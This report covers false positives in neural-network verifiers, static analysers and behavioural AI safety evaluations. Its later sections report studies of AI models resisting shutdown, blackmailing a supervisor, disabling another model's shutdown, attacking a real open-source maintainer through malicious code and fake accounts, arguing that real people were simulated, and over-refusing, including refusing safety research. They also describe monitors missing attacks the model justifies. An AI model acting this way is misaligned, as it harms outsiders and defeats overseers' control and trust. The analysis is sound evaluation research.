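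The Microsoft survey provides similar evidence. Only 9 per cent of respondents, about 34 people, had used an analyser and given it up. Of these, 24 per cent stopped because their team no longer required it, 21 per cent could not find a tool that suited them, and 18 per cent had moved to a team or company that did not use one. False warnings are not among these three main reasons, although Christakis and Bird conclude that high rates of them lead to disuse. The survey better supports the weaker claim that developers keep the tool but ignore it. One respondent described a team in which many people did this.

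About three quarters of the Microsoft developers would not wait more than a few minutes for results, though 57 per cent would accept a slower tool if it gave fewer false warnings. Several complained about tools whose output changes from one run to the next, because this makes it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Network verifiers have this problem whenever they run under a time limit, because a proof that takes 90 seconds on one machine may exceed a 100-second limit on a slower one.

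### Ignoring, suppressing and fixing the easy ones

The best record of how developers actually behave comes from the Linux kernel. Guo and Engler (2009) followed 2,125 Coverity warnings about the kernel from February 2006 to December 2007. A volunteer who investigated a warning could mark it as a true bug, a false positive or "unsure". Nobody was required to investigate, so the data show which warnings people chose to leave alone.

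Developers investigated warnings less often when they came from checks that were usually wrong. Across Coverity's checks, the correlation between the share of warnings that were false and the share that anyone investigated was −0.49, and the three checks with the most false warnings had the fewest investigations. For the two worst checks, developers looked at 72 per cent of the warnings from the first scan and substantially fewer from later scans. This drop is the study's strongest evidence that false warnings themselves discourage developers from investigating.

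A comparison within files is harder to interpret. After developers marked warnings in a file as true bugs, they investigated 67 per cent of the warnings there in the next scan. The figure was 56 per cent after false warnings and 50 per cent after warnings they had not investigated. Investigating any warning may be a sign that somebody looks after the file, which would explain why the figure was higher after false warnings than after uninvestigated ones. Files with many false warnings may also contain more confusing code, which would discourage developers in any case.

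Developers also dealt with the easy warnings first. Of the warnings they investigated within a year, they marked 33 per cent as true bugs and 17 per cent as unsure, which leaves 50 per cent false. Of those they investigated later, they marked 11 per cent as true bugs, 54 per cent as unsure and 35 per cent as false. The older warnings were no more likely to be marked false, but developers were more often unable to tell whether they were real bugs. The median fix for a Coverity warning was 3 lines long, compared with 11 for all kernel patches. One developer on the mailing list suspected that a colleague was silencing warnings without investigating their causes.

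Developers who ignore false warnings lose some information about where real bugs are. Directories with more false warnings also had more bugs that users later reported, with a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.56 for all warnings. Guo and Engler suggest that convoluted code both leads the analyser to report false warnings and hides real mistakes. It is not known whether the same holds for neural networks, but inputs near a decision boundary are harder to prove robust and also more likely to have real counterexamples nearby, so a cluster of undecided cases could be worth examining.

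Interviews help explain why developers stop reading warnings. *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at a large company and 4 graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought the tools were worthwhile, but 14 complained about the output, including the volume of false warnings, 17 about how hard the tools were to configure, and 19 about results they could not understand. Some said they would mind the false warnings less if the tools presented them better.

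The study did not measure how many warnings were false, so it cannot show how much of the irritation came from false alarms. All the participants had used an analyser, so the findings do not cover people who never tried one.

Suppressing warnings is more selective than ignoring them. In the Microsoft survey, 46 per cent of developers hid particular warnings, and those who did so with annotations in the source code mostly liked the method. Johnson and colleagues' interviewees wanted finer control. Most had no way to hide a warning temporarily, and one was reluctant to turn warnings off completely for fear of forgetting to turn them back on. Another wanted to record a conditional judgement, such as that a warning is harmless now but might matter after a certain change.

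Suppressing known false alarms would also work in network verification, but only for some alarms. A suppression in source code can remain valid while the surrounding code is unchanged. Retraining changes practically every weight, so a list of false alarms cleared for the old network can't be relied on for the new one. But a dismissal that depends on the specification, such as a note that a sensor never reads above 0.3, can remain valid after retraining if someone checks that the sensor has not changed.

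Some developers switch off whole checks. The most common complaint in the Microsoft survey was that the wrong checks, such as rules for naming variables, are on by default. Turning these off does little harm. Switching off a check because it is often wrong is riskier, since developers also lose its warnings about real bugs. Dropping the most troublesome outputs from the Airbus specification would be similarly risky, unless the engineers had a separate reason to think those outputs don't matter.

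Tool designers can also remove false warnings by giving up soundness. For example, a program that hits an error may throw an exception and jump to another part of the code, which adds many possible paths. Many analysers ignore these paths to run faster and print fewer false warnings. The Microsoft developers ranked this omission as the one they most wanted tools to avoid. But Christakis and Bird found no sign that developers who wanted these paths checked would also tolerate the extra false warnings.

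Giving up soundness to reduce false alarms can be a good trade for a tool meant to find bugs. It is a much worse trade for a network verifier, because PGD attacks already find most violations quickly and with little compute. The verifier adds a proof that no violations exist, which it can't provide if it is unsound.

### Refining a sound analyser until the alarms stop

Astrée shows that a tool can be sound, meaning that it misses no errors of the kinds it checks for, without raising many false alarms. It is an analyser for C programs that Patrick Cousot and colleagues in Paris began developing in 2001. It computes an overapproximation of the set of values a program's variables can take, so it can prove that the program never divides by zero, overflows a number or reads outside an array. In 2003 it proved this for the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a program of 132,000 lines,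 with no false alarms left.

The analyser that the team started from had raised about 1,200 alarms on this software. The team traced alarms back to the calculation where the bounds first became too loose, then added a way to describe sets of values that was suited to that calculation. One addition records limits on the sum or difference of two variables. Another connects true-or-false variables with the numbers that depend on them. A third encloses values in ellipses, because flight-control software contains many digital filters, which compute each new value from the previous two.

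The rotating square that caused a false alarm in the analysis of controllers shows why ellipses help. The upright boxes grew at every step until they passed the limit of 5. A circle of radius √2 also contains the starting square, but rotation leaves the circle unchanged, so the bound stays at about 1.42 however many steps the analysis covers. The circle is a looser fit than the square at the start, but it removes the false alarm because it suits the calculation that follows.

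This was feasible because flight-control code of this kind has a regular structure, runs in one long loop, and avoids features that are hard to analyse, such as recursion and dynamic memory allocation. The same refinements also worked on later programs in the family. On ordinary software, which lacks this regularity, a sound analyser can still raise a great many false alarms.

Network verification has a similar success with ACAS Xu, where the best current tools can settle every contest case. Those networks are also small, share one architecture and have stayed the same for years while developers improved their tools on them. A verification team at a company that retrains a large network every month has much less chance to refine its tools on a fixed network.

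### Letting a language model dismiss warnings

A language model could take over the tedious work of reading warnings. Du and colleagues tested this on the 433 Tencent warnings, of which 105 were real bugs. They tried plain prompts and two hybrid methods that also use static analysis. LLM4SA gives the model the warning and a large amount of surrounding code. LLM4PFA gives it the conditions under which the program can reach the suspicious line and asks whether they can all be true at once.

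| Model | Plain prompt: false warnings removed / real bugs dismissed | LLM4SA: removed / dismissed | LLM4PFA: removed / dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% / 34% | 84% / 16% | 98% / 25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26% / 17% | 89% / 28% | 94% / 12% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 52% / 38% | 96% / 35% | 98% / 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% / 16% | 92% / 14% | 95% / 14% |

Du and colleagues' main finding is that hybrid methods remove 94 to 98 per cent of false warnings while keeping most of the real bugs. That range comes from one method, LLM4PFA, which also dismissed between an eighth and a quarter of the real bugs. In its safest combination, with Claude Opus 4, it removed about 308 false warnings and dismissed about 13 real bugs. Two rounds of human review take about 20 minutes per false warning, so Tencent would save roughly 100 hours of work and miss one bug for every eight hours saved.

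Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the bugs. If the model replaces only one of the two rounds, as Du and colleagues suggest it could, the danger is smaller because a person still looks at every warning once, but the model also saves less work. The test may overstate how well the filters work, since the dataset leaves out every warning that Tencent's reviewers could not settle.

Accuracy is a poor way to compare such filters. LineVul, an older machine-learning method, labelled every warning in the dataset as false. Its accuracy was 76 per cent because 76 per cent of the warnings were false, but it found none of the 105 bugs.

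The mistakes all occur because a warning is harder to dismiss than to confirm. A warning is a claim that some input can trigger an error, so a model can confirm it by finding one such input, which anyone can check by running the program. Dismissing the warning requires ruling out every input, and there may be billions. A language model can argue that no input triggers the error, but a convincing argument can still overlook a case.

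*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in an Android sound driver that an earlier language-model filter and human reviewers had both overlooked. The code rejects any value above 16, copies the value into a variable n, and then writes to indices 1 through n − 1 of a 16-item array. This check doesn't guarantee that n is at most 16, because the original value has 64 bits and can be negative, while n has only 32 bits. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is below 16, but it becomes 17 when converted to 32 bits, so the loop writes past the end of the array.

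In their system, EVIDENT, the model instead writes a small test program, called a harness, that sets up the conditions under which the suspicious code runs. Frama-C/Eva, a sound analyser for C, then examines the code in that setting. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if Eva proves that the error cannot occur there. If Eva fails or runs out of time, the warning stays.

The weak point is the harness. If the model decides that the value in the sound driver is normally between 0 and 16 and writes that into the harness, Eva will correctly prove that a program nobody uses is safe. EVIDENT therefore makes three checks before it accepts a proof:

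1. Every number that matters to the warning must start with the full range its type allows, and the harness must not narrow that range before the original code begins.
2. Eva must actually reach the suspicious operation. Otherwise the absence of an alarm there means nothing.
3. The harness must not skip a step on the path that the original warning reported and still arrive at a later one.

The test set contained 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false. EVIDENT dismissed 102 of the false warnings with GPT-5.5, 98 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94 with GLM-5.1 and 78 with GPT-5.4 mini. It dismissed no real bugs with any of these models. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision itself, the competing methods dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs. They still scored 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher on accuracy, because they also dismissed more false warnings and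 accuracy gives equal weight to dismissing a real bug and keeping a false warning.

Using the weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini, made EVIDENT less useful but no less safe, as one would hope from a design in which the analyser decides on the model's proposals. GPT-5.4 mini often failed to produce a harness that passed the checks, which left 44 of the false warnings unresolved, compared with one for GPT-5.5.

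It lost none of the 40 bugs, but the true loss rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent, and 39 of the 40 bugs came from a single detector run on two groups of drivers. The three checks catch common mistakes in a harness but do not prove that it preserves every way of triggering the error. Li and colleagues also developed the checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, although a different model had written those harnesses. With GPT-5.5, each warning costs about 50 cents and takes about ten minutes.

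The same division of labour would suit network verifiers, and parts of it would be safer there. A language model could suggest which ReLU to split next, or which slopes to use for the lower lines in α-CROWN. A bad suggestion would waste time, but it could not produce a false proof, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound and every split covers all the cases. Letting the model choose the input set would bring back the problem with the harness. If the model narrowed the set to "realistic" inputs without reporting the change, a genuine alarm could disappear even though the verifier's proof was correct for the narrower set.

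## False positives in behavioural safety evaluations

No verifier can prove that a chatbot will never help someone build a weapon, because the networks are far too large for current tools and nobody has written "helps build a weapon" as a mathematical condition that a verifier could check. Developers instead use behavioural safety evaluations, which judge a model by its outputs on chosen prompts or in staged scenarios. These evaluations also produce false positives, marking safe cases as unsafe, but for different reasons than verifiers do.

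The term "false positive" covers three different errors. In over-refusal, a model or a filter in front of it refuses a harmless request. In grader error, a person or program marks a harmless output as a violation. The third error is misinterpreting provoked behaviour. The model did what the evaluators report, but the scenario pushed it to do so, and the result reveals little about ordinary use. Such cases resemble the genuine counterexamples that experts reject, because the output is real but people dispute whether the test case matters.

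A developer would fix over-refusal by changing the model or filter, grader error by changing the grader, and provoked behaviour by changing the scenario. A single "false-positive rate" for an evaluation is therefore hard to use unless readers know which of these errors it counts.

### Harmless requests that a model refuses

The early benchmarks for over-refusal used harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 of them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, which are needed because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the harmless ones. OR-Bench, from 2024, used language models to generate 80,000 harmless prompts of this kind.

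*RefusalBench* (2026) tests newer models on 36 biology research prompts, using a baseline wording and four other framings of each.

| Model | Refused, baseline | Refused, other framings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6–87.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0–35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0–86.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 4.4–31.1% |

Twelve of the 36 prompts are benign. In the baseline wording, Opus 4.7 refused them in 55 of 60 attempts, or 91.7 per cent. The paper's 95 per cent interval of 82 to 96 per cent treats the attempts as independent. But the five attempts that Opus 4.7 answered could all have used the same prompt, in which case the evidence would amount to 11 refusals out of 12, with an interval of about 65 to 99 per cent.

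Mistral Large 3 refused only once in 180 attempts with the baseline wording, so it answered nearly all the borderline prompts too. That is a good result for over-refusal but possibly a bad one for safety. A single change of framing took Nova Pro from almost no refusals to 87 per cent, which shows the risk of relying on one wording.

Developers report much lower rates on other subjects. In the system card released with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes over-refusal as very low on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. False positives are harder to avoid in cybersecurity. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

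Many refusals now come from classifiers, separate programs that screen the request or the answer. In January 2025, Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that its classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Fable 5's classifiers hand blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the figures for Fable 5 vary widely. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* cites Anthropic's early finding that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8 per cent of its tasks, mostly science questions, and another tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100 per cent of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

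These figures are compatible. If 3 per cent of sessions concerned biology or cybersecurity and all of them triggered a classifier, the overall rate would be 3 per cent, yet a biologist would hardly ever get an answer from Fable 5. An average over all users does not measure how often classifiers are triggered for people whose work is close to a forbidden subject.

None of these is a false-positive rate, either, because some of the blocked requests were dangerous. A trigger rate gives only an upper limit. If fewer than 5 per cent of sessions had a fallback, fewer than 5 per cent had a mistaken one. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for the actual number. The article's main example, a disease modeller whose sessions triggered the classifier on inputs like "Hello", proves that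 mistakes happen but not how often.

Anthropic also defines false positives more narrowly than a blocked user would. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it defines them as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and explains that the classifiers will still block some benign uses as a wider safety margin. A harmless question inside this margin is an over-refusal but does not count as a false positive, so a developer could reduce the reported rate just by widening the margin. Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards still triggered more easily than those of Claude Opus 5.

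One of Fable 5's safeguards, which concerns the development of advanced language models, triggered on only 0.03 per cent of queries. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that the greater harm is distrust, because many more users will suspect interference whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd.

### Harmless outputs that a grader marks as violations

Evaluators produce more transcripts than people can read, so they usually have a language model grade them. The grading rule can cause false positives even when the grader applies it correctly. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would run a command that shut it down. The researchers counted anything other than running the command at once as non-compliance, even if the model only listed the files in a folder first and then complied. In some runs the model issued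 no command, which also counted as non-compliance, although the researchers concluded from its reasoning that it was trying to accept the shutdown.

A broad category can have the same effect. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to grade simulated continuations of a cyberattack, and merged five categories of behaviour into two. One of these, "continued attacking", covers completing a harmful action, attempting one and preparing for one. It applied to 42 per cent of the 2,250 runs across ten models, but reading this as the share of runs that carried out an attack would overstate the result.

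There are few figures on how well graders agree with people. The developers of Bloom, an automated evaluation tool that Anthropic released in 2025, scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores with those of 11 language models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86. But rank correlation measures only whether the grader puts transcripts in the same order as people do. A grader that scored every transcript two points too high would have a perfect correlation and might still mark many harmless outputs as violations.

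Even an accurate grader will produce mostly false flags if real violations are rare. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts, of which 1 per cent are truly bad. The grader detects 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It then flags 90 of the 100 bad transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15 per cent, are right. In general, with a share p of bad transcripts, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

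p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

| Change to the example | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| The grader detects every bad transcript | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| The false-positive rate falls to 0.5% | 90 | 50 | 65% |
| 10% of transcripts are bad | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 0.1% of transcripts are bad | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| A second, independent grader reviews the flags | 81 | 25 | 77% |

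Improving detection barely changes the share, whereas reducing false positives changes it a lot. Adding a second grader with the same error rates also helps, but it discards 9 of the 90 real violations. A cascade of sound verifiers loses no real violations, because a proof can clear only false alarms. The last row is correct only if the two graders make unrelated mistakes, which is probably not true of two copies of the same language model.

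Small errors in the assumed false-positive rate can also badly distort an estimate of how common bad behaviour is. If the grader in the example had a true false-positive rate of 6 per cent instead of 5, it would flag 684 transcripts. An evaluator who still assumed 5 per cent would calculate (0.0684 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) and conclude that 2.2 per cent of transcripts were bad, more than twice the true share.

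Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search in which real violations were very rare. After finding four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. A grader with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 460,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, and one with a rate of 0.01 per cent would still have wrongly flagged about 920.

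Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the search would catch others. A search with a 47 per cent chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about one time in twenty. The known incidents may also be easier to find than others. Anthropic's previous search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out a set with internet access that contained the fourth incident.

Graders can mistake the worst cases for harmless ones. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's usual monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the four incidents, because the model justified the attack in its written reasoning. A filter may have few false positives because it accepts explanations like this one.

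### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Grading was only a small part of the argument about whether AI models resist being shut down. Researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had models solve a series of maths problems and fetch each new one with a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering questions.

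*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews results that Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026 for thirteen models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was instructed to give shutdown priority over every other instruction.

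DeepMind's researchers suspected that the models had simply received conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to accept a shutdown that would keep them from finishing. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
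| Shutdown takes precedence, and it should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it submits its answers | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the clarified instructions, in 500 runs each. The threat of being wiped did not make the models resist more, as it should have if they had been trying to survive. DeepMind concludes that the test gives little evidence of self-preservation and much better evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions.

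The rise from 84 to 100 per cent does not isolate the effect of priority, though, because the clarified prompt also told the model that the way to comply was to run the command again. Some of the improvement may have come from models that had been trying to comply in the wrong way. DeepMind also tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own test and found them less effective than the ones it had written, so the exact wording matters. Even for the same prompt, no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

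Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* argues that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore difficult to interrupt. This argument does not depend on the models having a survival instinct. A commenter on DeepMind's post made a similar objection. Safety researchers have long predicted that a capable system would avoid shutdown because shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal, and the models did just that. A developer can stop one such behaviour with an instruction but cannot list all of them in a prompt.

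Another commenter distinguished protecting one task in progress from a general tendency to stay in operation. The narrower explanation is enough to account for the results, so they give no extra evidence for the general one. The first commenter saw no real difference, because a model that reasons this way about one task could do so about many.

Much of this disagreement is about what the experiment was supposed to detect. The Palisade results are a true positive in the sense that they show a model with a task may interfere with its off switch unless someone gives it very clear instructions. But the 93 per cent of runs in which Gemini did not comply at once are mostly a false positive if they are taken as evidence that a model values its own survival.

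Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Palisade's results that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The task involved no serious harm, it was a single task, the problem lay mostly with one model, and clearer instructions can remove the behaviour. The third reason is the weakest, because Grok 4 stood out only after the prompt told models to comply. Without that instruction, three models from two companies resisted about nine times in ten.

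The results of other shutdown experiments are harder to attribute to ambiguity. Anthropic gave Claude 4 a set of fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. According to the forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, some models in these experiments still resorted to blackmail when the prompt contained explicit safety warnings.

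Such results reveal more about ordinary use the more often ordinary prompts resemble the test. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on another DeepMind study, in which scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the model's goal. Prompts from businesses almost never contained such language. But Dawn Song, whose team found models protecting other models from shutdown, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress goals either. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had previously worked well. Song's result shows that emphasis on goals can't explain every case, although a scenario without it may still be atypical.

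### Replaying an incident with the facts changed

DeepMind changed one part of the scenario to see whether the behaviour went away. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later did the same with an incident that had affected real people. In July 2026 it was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs, 10 of which involved unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs. The other models accounted for one in their combined 79 runs.

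In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the target uses. It submitted the code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

There were good reasons to suspect that the test set-up had provoked the behaviour. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to Cyber Daily, the institute found that a mistake in the set-up had left the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. It also found that its staff had not thought it necessary to forbid social engineering. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported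 that the researchers did not yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

If the attack had come from an honest mistake about who was real, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They took the record of the run up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and produced a summary of it. Long runs normally use such summaries, because the full record becomes too long for the model to process.
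2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program invented the responses of the websites and tools. Nothing reached the real internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

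The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no added information to all 16 pieces. The added information changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four pieces, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had a much larger effect, although Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Similarly, a sufficiently blunt instruction removed most of the behaviour seen from Grok 4 in the shutdown test. But ambiguity is a poor excuse here, because Mythos 5's own answers show that it could work out from the summary that the attack was forbidden, yet it attacked unless the summary explicitly prohibited it.

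The replay has its own bias, because it starts from one of the worst transcripts, with the attack already planned. It tests whether the model will stop, so its 100 per cent result is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start attacking people.

The result also depends on what the question in step 4 asks. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm a real person. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear for just three of them, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

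Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic environment, although the model came out in June 2026. Every clearly invalid argument supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. The researchers take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning".

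That interpretation is plausible, but the experiment lacks a useful control. The maintainer was real, so bad arguments were more likely to support the wrong answer. A replay with a simulated target and an attack that would not help with the task could show whether the errors depend on the model's task or just come from a habit of calling things simulated.

The same team tested eight models on 100 invented cybersecurity challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, so it included the pressure that may have provoked the original behaviour.

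| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
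| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The scenario does not force the behaviour, since its rate ranged from 0 to 60 per cent across models under the same pressure. That is good evidence that Mythos 5's result reflects something about the model, but it does not show how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary security work, where most tasks have a solution.

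Simulation can bias these figures in either direction. A model that recognises the target as fake may attack it even though it would spare a real one, in which case the test overstates the danger. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 per cent for the others. This makes Astra's 32 per cent result hard to interpret.

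A model that recognises a test of its alignment may behave unusually well. The possibility of being tested appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, but it appeared much more often in the reasoning of the newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

They advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour because the model called its surroundings simulated. Mythos 5 did so in July, but the target was a real person. A developer who discarded every such transcript as a false positive would have discarded that one too. OpenAI has found similar statements in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

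### How these errors differ from a verifier's

| | Sound formal check | Behavioural safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of error | False alarms only, apart from software bugs and rounding | False positives and missed violations |
| Checkable witness | Often a candidate input, which one run of the network confirms or refutes | A transcript, which shows what the model did but not whether it was harmful or typical |
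| Effect of more computing | Can settle the case with a proof or a counterexample | Reduces sampling error, but cannot settle what counts as a violation |
| Who defines the truth | Whoever wrote the specification, before the check | Whoever wrote the policy, the grading rule and the scenario, sometimes after seeing the results |
| What a clean result proves | The specification holds for every allowed input | These runs contained no violation that the grader noticed |

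The difference is greatest when an evaluation finds no failures. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 runs, which limits its true rate on scenarios of this kind to about 0.6 per cent. But the main reason it gave for stopping was a practical obstacle. The rate could be much higher in a scenario with fewer obstacles, and more runs of the same 100 scenarios would not reveal this.

Unfinished runs can also be mistaken for clean ones. Opus 4.8 writes such long reasoning that 153 of its 200 runs reached the transcript length limit before they had used all their turns. A run that was cut off before any attack counted as a run without one, whereas a verifier would have reported a timeout. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore warn that the true rate may be above 8 per cent.

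Over-refusal can also make a model's evaluation results look better. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research at all. A model that refuses a harmless task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so a refusal should not count as a pass. UK AISI acknowledges that, even on completed tasks, the method might miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident of success.

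## Acting on results that stay undecided

A release date can arrive before the verifier has proved a network safe or found a violation. Someone must then decide whether to treat the case as a violation, restrict the network to inputs for which a proof exists, add a second controller for the other inputs, estimate the remaining risk by sampling, or accept that risk and record it. The choice depends mostly on how bad a violation would be and how much control the operator has over the inputs.

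### What an unfinished check has already proved

A bound that is too loose to prove the specification still proves a weaker one. The triangle relaxation cannot prove y ≤ 0.6 for the worked network, but it does prove y ≤ 0.75. That is enough if the machine that receives y works safely up to 0.8. The 0.8 limit has to come from the machine's design, because an engineer who picks a new limit after seeing the bound is only changing the specification to fit the result.

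Branch and bound also leaves proofs for parts of the input set. In the worked network, interval arithmetic needs only a few checks to prove the specification for every x from −1 to 0.5. If time runs out there, three quarters of the range is settled and only x between 0.5 and 1 is open. When a verifier splits on ReLUs instead, the settled parts are not boxes, but running the network on an input and seeing which ReLUs are active still easily shows whether the input belongs to one. The list of settled subproblems is therefore worth saving along with the final "unknown".

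### Blocking, restricting and falling back

Suppose blocking a network causes a loss B, releasing one that violates its specification causes a loss V, and an undecided case is a violation with probability p. Blocking then has the lower expected loss if p is greater than B/V. In the verification contest, where a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, a tool gains on average by answering "holds" whenever it is more than 93.75 per cent sure. If a crash is a million times worse than a delay, an engineer would have to be 99.9999 per cent sure that the network meets its specification before releasing it.

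A failed attack gives much less confidence than that, and past results are little help in estimating p because the share of false alarms varied so widely between benchmarks. This is a good reason to block by default when a violation could kill someone. Blocking also leaves it to the developer to resolve an unclear result, which they can try to do by retraining the network or running a stronger verifier. But blocking is not always the safe option, because if the network would replace a less reliable system, the delay keeps that system in use.

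Restricting a system to the conditions under which it has been proved safe keeps the guarantee intact. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used the verifier Venus to analyse the safe operating conditions of two networks developed by Boeing. Such conditions are useful if the operator can keep the system within them. This is possible for a machine that reads handwritten digits and can pass difficult ones to a clerk, but not for an aircraft that must respond to whatever other aircraft it meets. Restriction is also nearly useless for most image classifiers, because the proofs cover only small neighbourhoods of particular test images, and the next image from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all of them.

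A fallback controller handles inputs that the operator cannot avoid. A monitor checks whether each input lies in the proved region and switches to a simpler controller if it does not. For ACAS Xu, the fallback could be the two-gigabyte lookup table that the networks replaced. If the open regions covered 3 per cent of the table, storing that part would take about 60 megabytes. A false alarm would then use some memory and perhaps reduce performance on the affected inputs, but it would not delay the release.

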